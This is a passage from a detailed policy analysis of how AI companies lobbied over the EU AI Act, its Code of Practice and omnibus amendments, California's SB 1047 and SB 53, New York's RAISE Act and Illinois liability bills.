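The American companies kept lobbying through the trilogues. Meta sent member governments a 134-page table rewriting dozens of provisions, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Microsoft wanted to remove references to independent experts from the duties on foundation models. Microsoft and Google opposed disclosure of copyrighted training data and wanted transparency rules to exclude text. In October 2023, when negotiators were considering outside audits for the most capable models, Microsoft argued that the law should cover only that top tier. Google asked negotiators to reject the tier.

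The most effective resistance came from governments that hoped to build up European AI companies. Former Meta and Google researchers had founded Mistral in Paris that spring. One of its advisers was Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, who had said in office, "we need more regulation". In 2023 he helped organize an open letter in which 150 companies warned that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) writes that his Mistral shares reportedly earned him €23 million. In Germany, the startup Aleph Alpha met ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November. In its lobbying papers, it asked the government to regulate applications of AI rather than the models themselves, as OpenAI and Microsoft had also argued.

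In November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed that developers follow codes of conduct instead, at first without penalties. Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting over the issue. After 36 hours of talks in December, the two sides compromised. Transparency duties would apply to all general-purpose models, and safety duties would also apply to those trained with the most computing power. The deal left out most of Parliament's other demands, including checks on how models affect fundamental rights.

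There is some direct evidence that startups influenced the French position. After a dinner with President Macron to which Mistral was also invited, Stanislas Polu, the founder of another French startup, wrote that he had been able to say something one week and see the head of state act on it the next. But the French and German governments also had their own reasons. They wanted national AI champions, and when companies told them regulation would prevent this, many officials already feared the same.

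The three governments had wanted no binding rules for models but accepted some, so Corporate Europe Observatory's conclusion that the startups and Big Tech "captured" the process is too strong. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, called the final Act "perfectly manageable", but that doesn't show who was responsible for the text.

In February 2024 Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the deal was already being prepared during the negotiations. He reported that people involved had noticed Microsoft and Google lobbying less late in the talks, while Mistral argued against rules for models. Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to find out whether Mistral had acted as a front for Microsoft. The timing justified the question but does not prove that Microsoft directed Mistral's lobbying.

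### What the Act requires of models

The Act became law in 2024. It covers companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market wherever they are based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Each developer must:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, including its energy use, and give it to the authorities on request;
- tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do;
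- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Developers who release a model under a free and open license are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act uses that term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models, and presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

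A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. The threshold of 10^25 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) applies to the total used in training, regardless of how fast the computers run. Engineers estimate this total by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) by the number of tokens (the word fragments it trains on) and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, but doubling the parameters would raise the total to about 1.2 × 10^25, which is above it.

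Legislators chose computing power because a developer can calculate it before release, but it is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can therefore try to show that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them (including by simulating attacks), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Commission can fine developers who break the rules for general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

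Neither side of the 2023 dispute got everything it wanted. Microsoft got its way on independent evaluation of models, which the Act does not require, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a study from the Washington think tank CSIS. But Microsoft and Google lost on training data, which developers must summarize publicly, and on transparency rules, which cover text. The study also finds that the EU rules apply to more models and more kinds of risk than any American state law.

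### The Code of Practice

The Act states these duties in general terms. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how companies can meet them, and companies that sign it can prove compliance more easily. Thirteen experts appointed by the Commission began drafting the code in September 2024 and received comments from about 1,000 participants, according to Euronews (2025).

The drafting also led to a dispute about access. The European Commission invited model developers to separate workshops with the experts, saying the Code was mainly addressed to them. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl said this gave the developers a structural advantage, and that they used it to weaken the rules for advanced AI. Nemitz and Oueslati's *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (June 2025) said the Commission was also giving a few leading American companies privileged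 access as the work neared its end. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that others praised the process as inclusive but found it too fast and too technical for many participants.

Some consultation with developers was unavoidable, because they know how their models are tested. The objection to closed workshops is that nobody else can correct what the companies say there. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*.

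The experts published the Code on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and Aleph Alpha among the signatories. Anthropic said the Code reflected transparency and safety principles it had long supported. Google signed but warned that the EU's rules could slow innovation.

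Meta refused to sign the Code, saying that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. Meta argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act and prove its compliance in some other way. xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the Code would badly harm innovation and that the copyright provisions were an overreach.

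Both decisions fit what the companies had said before. Meta's leaders had never accepted the case for special rules on powerful models, while Musk had warned about extreme risks for years. xAI's choice also suited its interests, since it avoided commitments about its training data. The safety chapter goes further than the Act by expecting signatories, with some exceptions, to have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI all accepted this.

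### What the lobbying counts show

Corporate Europe Observatory supplies most of the figures on AI lobbying in Brussels. In *Byte by byte*, it counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior Commission officials in 2023, up to the autumn. Of these, 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics. The Observatory later put industry's share for the full year at 78 percent. Members of the European Parliament registered 277 meetings on AI over a similar period, about two-thirds of them with industry.

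These counts are good evidence that companies had far more access than their critics. They are much weaker evidence of influence, because the public record seldom shows what a company asked for. The counts come from searching meeting titles for terms such as "artificial intelligence", so they omit meetings that officials described differently or did not register. "Industry" also includes companies with opposing interests, such as developers who wanted duties placed on their customers and customers who wanted those duties placed on developers.

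The digital industry's declared spending on all EU lobbying, not just on the AI Act, rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). LobbyControl's *The EU’s 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) lists Meta as the biggest corporate spender, at more than €10 million a year, followed by Amazon at €9 million, Apple at €8 million and Microsoft at €7 million.

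Those sums cover everything the companies lobby on, including competition, privacy and social media law, and the EU register does not separate out AI. Companies declare their spending in bands, and LobbyControl uses the bottom of each band, so its totals tend to be low. Registration is also voluntary, and entries are often wrong. After the two groups complained about suspicious entries in 2025, companies and officials made corrections worth almost €48 million across all industries, nearly all of which lowered the declared total.

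### The digital omnibus

In July 2025, the month the experts finished the Code, Mensch and the heads of other large European companies asked the Commission to pause the Act's main obligations for two years. The Commission refused, and in late October it still said it was not considering a pause, according to Euronews (2025). Three weeks later it proposed postponing the duties for high-risk AI by more than a year as part of a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws.

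Several groups had asked for something similar. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) compares their requests with the Commission's proposal. DigitalEurope, a trade association whose members include the largest American technology companies, wanted the high-risk duties to begin at least 12 months after the relevant technical standards were ready. CCIA, another technology trade association, asked for a similar delay to the whole Act. Meta wanted the EU to stop implementing and enforcing the Act while rewriting it. Its chief lobbyist, Joel Kaplan, had said in February 2025 that the company would seek President Trump's help when it felt EU regulation discriminated against it.

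The Commission's stated reason for the delay was that companies should have standards and guidelines before the high-risk duties took effect, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The European standards bodies had missed their deadline, so legislators had a reason to support postponement apart from any lobbying. But the Commission had mostly consulted industry. Of 138 attendees at five workshops on the package, 114 represented companies and nine represented civil society, according to LobbyControl.

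Parliament and the Council changed the proposal before adopting it, so similarities between the Commission's text and the industry's requests are incomplete evidence of what companies won. The AI part of the package took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026) and changed the timetable as follows.

| Rule | Original start | Start after the omnibus |
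|---|---|---|
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Ban on AI that makes intimate images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
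| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems built into products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The trade associations got their delay, but the new dates are fixed and will apply even if the standards are late again. Google had asked for wider permission to use sensitive personal data to detect bias in AI systems, and the omnibus extended that permission, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Other changes went against the companies. Legislators added the new bans after users of xAI's chatbot, Grok, generated sexualized images of real people. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, gained exclusive oversight of systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026).

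Meta did not get the pause it had asked for. In a paper for Ireland's Council presidency, which began in July 2026, it said the omnibus "falls significantly short" and called for a complete overhaul of EU digital law.

In 2022 the large developers wanted the law to regulate risky uses of AI, not general-purpose models. As of December 2026, the rules for models are in force and the Commission can fine developers who break them, though models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The duties for companies that sell high-risk systems, such as software for ranking job applicants, do not apply until December 2027.

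## California's SB 1047

In February 2024, two months after EU negotiators agreed on safety duties for the models trained with the most computing power, Scott Wiener proposed similar duties in California. Wiener was a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. His bill, SB 1047, dealt with catastrophes such as AI-assisted biological attacks, the kind of danger the companies' leaders had described to the US Senate. It was milder than the plan Altman had put to senators nine months earlier in that it did not require a license.

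### What the bill required

Wiener's first version covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. His office estimated in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* that such a model would cost more than $100 million to train and would be substantially more powerful than any that then existed. Each developer would have had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". Foley & Lardner's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems* describes this as a reasonable belief that a model did not have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability, even allowing for later modifications. A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have reviewed developers' certifications and issued guidance.

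The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), no longer contained that determination. It covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP and also cost more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned such a model, meaning that it trained an existing model further, took on the same duties if it used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $10 million. No existing model had reached the $100 million threshold when the Assembly voted, according to ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*. The developer of a covered model would have had to:

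- write a safety and security protocol before training began, follow it, and publish a copy with trade secrets and dangerous details removed;
- protect the model against theft and misuse;
- be able to shut down promptly the training and every copy of the model under its control;
- test before release whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and withhold it if the risk was unreasonable;
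- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and publish a redacted version of the report;
- report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

"Critical harm" meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also included mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes a model committed with little human oversight. Other harms of similar gravity also counted. The definition excluded harm that a model enabled with information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

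The bill also barred developers from silencing or punishing employees who told the attorney general or the labor commissioner about violations or unreasonable risks. This protection covered contractors and unpaid advisers, and applied even if the employer had broken no law.

The attorney general could sue a developer whose violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for later ones. The attorney general could also seek damages, or ask a court for an injunction before any harm had occurred.

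### Anthropic's requests and the August amendments

Much of this moderation came late. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, in a letter headed "support if amended", that it would support the bill if legislators made all the changes it listed. It wanted the state to punish companies for causing catastrophes but leave most decisions about prevention to the companies.

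Wiener amended the bill on 15 August. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains the changes from the point of view of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a co-sponsor of the bill. His account and the final text together show which of Anthropic's main requests succeeded.

| Bill in July 2024 | Anthropic's request | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Large penalties for an inadequate protocol, even without harm | Act before harm only if a protocol is missing, ignored or misrepresented, or if a catastrophe is imminent | Penalties mainly for actual harm or an imminent threat; injunctions still possible earlier |
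| New Frontier Model Division | Abolish it | Abolished; an existing agency took over its main tasks, under a nine-member board |
| No list of factors for judging a developer's care | Make the quality of its protocol a factor | Request granted |
| Penalty of perjury for false certifications | Remove it | Request granted |
| Uniform pricing for computing power and models | Remove it | Request granted |
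| Identity checks on cloud customers who buy enough computing power to train a covered model | Remove them | Checks kept |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | Allow 15 days | Still 72 hours |
| Broad whistleblower protection | Limit it to false statements and breaches of the protocol, and to direct employees | Lighter duties for contractors, but still broad protection |

The amendments also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe with a duty of "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law. The change matters because a court can judge whether a developer took sensible precautions, even though no developer can be sure what a new model will do.

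Anthropic clearly had some influence, though others wanted several of the same changes. Calvin credits conversations with industry, academics and open-source developers. Wiener had already told an audience of startup founders that he was open to dropping the Frontier Model Division, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI* (2024). The strongest sign of Anthropic's influence is the clause on the quality of a protocol, which closely follows the company's proposal.

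On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original". Amodei, who signed the letter, did not ask Newsom to sign the bill, but judged that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", adding that the company was "not certain of this". He called compliance feasible and warned that the remaining provisions could lead to overreach.

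Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose account of the fight was based on anonymous supporters of the bill, overstated the support in Amodei's letter when it wrote that Anthropic "ultimately came out in support". The letter was consistent with the July promise, since Anthropic had said it might or might not support a bill with only some of its changes. It was also useful to Wiener, because a company that would be subject to the law was telling the governor it could comply.

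### Should the state wait for harm?

Anthropic's main objection is hard to reconcile with its own account of the danger. In July it wrote that models would very likely become capable of catastrophic harm in the near future and that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage the risk. In August Amodei said serious misuse could be as little as one to three years away. If that is right, a law that applies mostly after a catastrophe is a poor safeguard. No company could compensate the victims of a biological attack that killed thousands, and the prospect of bankruptcy would do little to deter a startup that already expects to fail unless it releases its model.

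The company answered that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its own safety policy was less than a year old, and its staff had found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. A state agency with no experience building models could easily have required the whole industry to run the wrong tests.

This is a good argument against having the state write the tests, but a less convincing one for stopping the state from acting against a company whose plan is plainly inadequate. Under Anthropic's July proposal, a developer could have published a weak protocol, followed it, and faced no action until a catastrophe was imminent or had happened. Amodei acknowledged part of this problem in August, when he wrote that transparency alone would let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices", but his remedy was still mainly liability. He thought detailed rules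 might make sense in as little as two to three years, though by his own forecast the first serious misuse might have occurred by then.

Anthropic opposed some early enforcement but not all of it, and the final bill gave it most of what it wanted on penalties. The bill still let the attorney general seek an injunction, a power Amodei called "a vector for overreach". Calvin pointed out that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. A model that could help someone kill thousands of people seems to pose such a threat.

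### OpenAI's case for federal rules

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill outright in a letter to Wiener sent the same day as Anthropic's letter to Newsom. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, agreed with the aim of developing frontier models safely. But he argued that the federal government should do the regulating, because weapons risks are a matter of national security, federal agencies have the experts, and a "patchwork of state laws" would slow American companies down. He also warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

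The argument about expertise has some merit, because federal agencies hold secret information about biological and nuclear weapons that California does not. Even Amodei accepted that these issues might in theory be best handled by the federal government. Wiener's bill partly addressed this problem. It would have required developers to consider guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body for testing models, and required the state's audit rules to be consistent with that guidance. It also would not have applied where federal law preempted it.

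The larger difficulty was that there was no comparable federal law to wait for. Kwon wrote that lawmakers had presented "a series of bills to regulate frontier AI models" and named three that OpenAI supported. By his description, one would give Congress's backing to the AI Safety Institute, another would widen access to research computing, and the third would fund AI education. None would have required a developer to test a model or keep a dangerous one off the market. His other examples were international declarations, voluntary commitments and Biden's executive order, which Trump revoked five months after Kwon wrote.

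Amodei drew the opposite conclusion because he feared that Congress "simply will not" act in time. Kwon didn't say when he expected a federal law or propose any text for one. If Newsom followed Kwon's advice, developers would have no binding duty to prevent catastrophic harm until Congress acted.

Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Kwon did object to state officials enforcing safety protocols, but Wiener was nearly right, since Kwon named no duty that OpenAI would be unable to meet. Wiener also said the company had acknowledged that the bill was workable, but Kwon's letter does not include this.

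Two former OpenAI employees were harsher in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024). They told Newsom and legislative leaders that they had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop AI safely. They wrote of Altman, "Now, when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it." They argued that the bill mostly required what OpenAI had already promised voluntarily, and that the federal bills Kwon cited would neither protect whistleblowers nor prevent a foreseeable catastrophe. They called the talk of an exodus "contrived" because the law would apply to anyone doing business in California, wherever they were.

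By August 2024, Altman had stopped asking for the federal agency he had once called for. He could answer that he had never asked for state law, but his opposition to SB 1047 would be easier to accept as a preference for federal regulation if OpenAI had been promoting a federal bill with similar duties.

The two men's criticism also drew on their experience at OpenAI. Kokotajlo told CalMatters that he had witnessed a breach of safety procedure in 2022, when Microsoft gave a few thousand users in India an early OpenAI model without approval. He believed the bill would have prevented this or led an employee to report it. Departing staff also had to promise not to criticize OpenAI or risk losing valuable equity. Asked about its treatment of whistleblowers, the company said that it had removed those terms and that its policy protected employees' right to raise concerns with any government agency.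 Kwon's letter didn't discuss the bill's whistleblower provisions. The Markup found that Meta, Microsoft and Google had said little about them in their long letters.

### Google, Meta and Musk

Google warned legislators that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to The Markup. ThePrint attributes a similar warning to Meta. Google had already adopted a safety framework that Anthropic described as similar in spirit to the protocols in the bill, so having to write such a document can't have been its main objection. It could still object to audits, liability and a state official judging whether its precautions were adequate.

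Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, wrote to Wiener in June that the bill created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and put "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Anthropic at least partly agreed with the complaint about standards. The complaint about open source concerned Meta's downloadable Llama models.

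Legislators amended the bill to address some of these objections. In the final version, the duty to shut down a model applied only to copies the developer controlled, so Meta would not have had to recall Llama from other people's computers. A company that spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning could become responsible as a developer, and Meta would not have been liable if its model made no material contribution to the harm. But Meta would still have had to take reasonable care to prevent people from cheaply removing a model's safeguards and using it for an attack. That duty would have been much more burdensome for a company that gives its models away than for one that runs them on its own servers and can cut off a customer. Whether the extra burden is unfair depends on how dangerous the models become.

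Smaller companies also complained, although the bill exempted nearly all of them. More than 130 startup founders signed a letter from the investor Y Combinator claiming that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener answered that developers risked jail only for perjury, if they lied to the state about a model. The August amendments removed that risk too. When critics predicted that companies would leave, he replied that the industry had said the same about California's 2018 privacy law. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder investment and weaken the country's lead in technology.

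Elon Musk supported SB 1047, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills*, and Astral Codex Ten lists xAI as a supporter too. His support fits his long record of warnings about AI, even though the law would have bound xAI once it trained a large enough model. Neither source gives his views on particular clauses, so his position is much less well documented than Anthropic's. Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety, also advised xAI on safety and helped to persuade Musk, according to a guess in Astral Codex Ten.

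### The votes and the veto

The Senate approved an earlier version 32–1 in May. The Assembly passed the final bill on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to it the next day. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an encyclopedia entry, gives the final tallies as 48–16 in the Assembly and 30–9 in the Senate. Wiener's office announced them at the time as 49–15 and 29–9.

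Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September. His main objection was that it singled out models by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system. In his view, any law had to be based on evidence about what AI systems could do and keep pace with the technology.

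The bill did have the weakness raised in the first objection. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing threshold, but not the $100 million minimum training cost, which would have risen only with inflation. A dangerous model that cost $20 million to train would not have been covered. But that is a reason to broaden the bill, which most of its opponents had complained was already too broad. Astral Codex Ten doubted that anyone actually held Newsom's view.

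His second objection resembles the argument OpenAI and Microsoft had made in Brussels for regulating how AI is used, and it applies poorly to this bill. A terrorist who adapts a model to design a weapon will not comply with rules for high-risk uses. The bill also did not regulate basic functions as such, because the developer's duties concerned only critical harms.

Newsom did not adopt OpenAI's central argument. He wrote that California did have a role in regulating risks to national security, and that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress failed to act. In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener replied that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and said he would have welcomed these criticisms while there was still time to change the text.

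### Who lobbied Newsom

Opponents and supporters of the bill publicly lobbied Governor Newsom. OpenAI sent him a copy of its letter, and a coalition of trade associations and other groups asked him to veto the bill. Nancy Pelosi and other Democrats in California's congressional delegation also opposed it, and House Science Committee Democrats (2024) told the Assembly's speaker that substantial problems remained after the August amendments. Hollywood actors and directors urged Newsom to sign the bill, as did at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. The employees' letter, dated 9 September, appears in another copy of the encyclopedia entry.

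Lobbying and political donations are harder to connect to Newsom's decision. Meta and Google together spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying California's legislature, governor's office and agencies from January through June 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times. That sum covered dozens of other policies as well as SB 1047, and the period ended two months before the bill reached Newsom. The newspaper also reports that several technology executives and investors, including the startup investor Ron Conway, each gave more than $100,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021.

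Astral Codex Ten reports that Conway apparently lobbied against the bill, infers that Newsom owed him favors, and suggests something similar may be true of two other investors, Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan. The donation is on record, but the account of the lobbying relies on the blog's sources, and the claim that lobbying decided the outcome is a guess. Teri Olle, whose organization co-sponsored the bill, also blamed the veto on the power of the "deep pocketed tech industry" without citing a particular meeting or request.

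Newsom's own remarks gave the theory some support. Days before the veto he said of such bills that "it depends on who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive they were. But he didn't name the callers, and he had approved other measures that technology companies opposed. That month he signed a law limiting "addictive feeds" for children over the objections of Chamber of Progress, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google. He may also have disliked SB 1047 for his own reasons, since he had warned against overregulating AI months earlier and had been friendly to the industry since he was mayor of San Francisco.

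When he announced the veto, Newsom also appointed experts to advise the state on AI safeguards. They included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who had publicly opposed the bill and whose startup had backing from Andreessen Horowitz, according to an article that Astral Codex Ten quotes. A year later, Anthropic (2025) endorsed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, without the doubts it had expressed about SB 1047.

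## State transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed a milder bill by the same senator, and New York and Illinois soon adopted similar laws. All three laws require developers to publish their safety practices and report incidents, but not to get government approval for a model. Developers' positions ranged from early endorsement to requests for an exemption. In Illinois, OpenAI first backed a rival bill that would have limited its liability for catastrophes.

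### What the three laws require

California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) and Illinois's SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) have almost identical definitions. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now closely follows California's law too, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

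These laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in SB 1047. They define catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

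| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Mostly 1 January 2027; framework and audits 1 January 2028 |
| Developers with the fullest duties | Revenue above $500 million a year | Same | Same |
| Safety framework | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it |
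| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

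Each law centers on a safety framework, in which a developer describes how it tests for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies and how it decides whether to release a model. The state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, but none of the laws sets a minimum level of safety for the framework. The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company subject to all of a law's requirements, whereas the EU can fine a developer up to 3 percent of revenue.

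Developers seldom disclose how much computing power they use, so outsiders can't easily tell whom the laws cover. CSIS, citing estimates by the research group Epoch AI, counted only three models above the computing threshold in May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. Anthropic had no model in that count, but in December 2025 it became the first major developer to publish a plan for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

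### SB 53: an endorsement and a request for an exemption

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025. In July legislators added a duty to hire a third-party evaluator, an outside body that tests a developer's models or audits its safety practices. They removed it in early September, according to Villpress' *Anthropic endorses California’s AI safety bill, SB 53*. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists other late changes:

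- the maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million;
- whistleblower protection no longer covered contractors;
- some kinds of incident now counted only if they caused harm;
- developers could give the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they used internally, instead of publishing the assessments.

Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, days after the audit requirement was removed, and was the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED. It still preferred federal rules, but wrote in its announcement that "powerful AI advancements won’t wait for consensus in Washington". In 2024, Amodei had given the same reason for taking state law seriously. The endorsement came before Newsom had decided whether to sign, but it applies only to the milder text and doesn't show whether Anthropic would have accepted audits or a $10 million fine.

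In August, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had written to Newsom asking California to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. The letter did not name SB 53. OpenAI had already done both, so the proposal would have let it meet any new state requirement without doing anything more.

There was a reasonable case for accepting the EU code, which demands more than SB 53, but a much weaker one for accepting a federal agreement. Such agreements are voluntary, and a company could let an agency test its models without publishing a safety framework or reporting incidents. The final law grants a small part of the request by allowing California to accept a federal standard for incident reporting in place of its own, but only if the federal standard is at least as strict. OpenAI welcomed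 the signed law as a step toward harmonization with federal rules. OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode, one of the bill's three sponsors, in its lawsuit with Musk.

The evidence on Google is indirect. Chamber of Progress, a trade association that has Google as a partner, and the Consumer Technology Association both lobbied against the bill, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic endorses California’s AI safety bill, SB 53*. Meta called the law a positive step after Newsom had signed it.

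### How New York's bill shrank

New York's legislature passed a much tougher bill in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it, and the amendments became law in March 2026. The final law differs from earlier versions in these ways:

| Provision | Earlier version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
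| Test for a large developer | Spending on computing power | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| Cheaper models distilled from larger ones, meaning trained on their output | Covered above $5 million in computing costs | No special mention |
| Release of models that pose too high a risk | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Independent audits | Required | Optional |
| Whistleblower protection | Included | Absent |
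| Deaths or serious injuries that count as a catastrophe | At least 100 | More than 50 |

The lower casualty threshold made the law broader, and the amendments added loss of human control over a model to the risks it covers. But most changes helped developers. The revenue test, for example, exempts a well-funded startup from the main duties until its revenue reaches the threshold. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the test as identical to California's.

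Hochul was directly responsible for much of this. City & State (2025) reports that she opened negotiations with a text "nearly verbatim" to SB 53, and that legislators then won back some of what she had cut. The 72-hour reporting deadline was probably one of their gains, since SB 53 allows 15 days. She may not have made every cut, because CSIS traces the audit and whistleblower clauses to the bill's initial version.

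Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, and City & State writes that SB 53 had also changed "at the behest of" powerful AI developers, but neither account names a company. Anthropic had no official position when the New York bill passed. Its co-founder Jack Clark complained on X that the bill was too broad and could endanger smaller companies, but this does not establish that Anthropic helped cause the cuts. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president later helped fund a super PAC that campaigned against Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor.

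### Illinois: the liability shield

In April 2026 WIRED reported that OpenAI was supporting SB 3444, an Illinois bill to limit developers' liability for catastrophes. WIRED called this a shift from the company's earlier habit of opposing liability bills (quoted in Miller, 2026, *It's just a bill*). Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 4 February, and it was still in committee in April, according to PPC Land.

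The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, would have shielded a developer from liability if its model contributed to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or to $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or criminal conduct without meaningful human intervention. To qualify, the developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before release, and publish a report on the model, and it must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Ordinary negligence, the basis for liability under SB 1047, would not have removed the protection. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked on stricter liability bills, told Fortune (2026) that developers would get "near total protection" in return for a very weak requirement.

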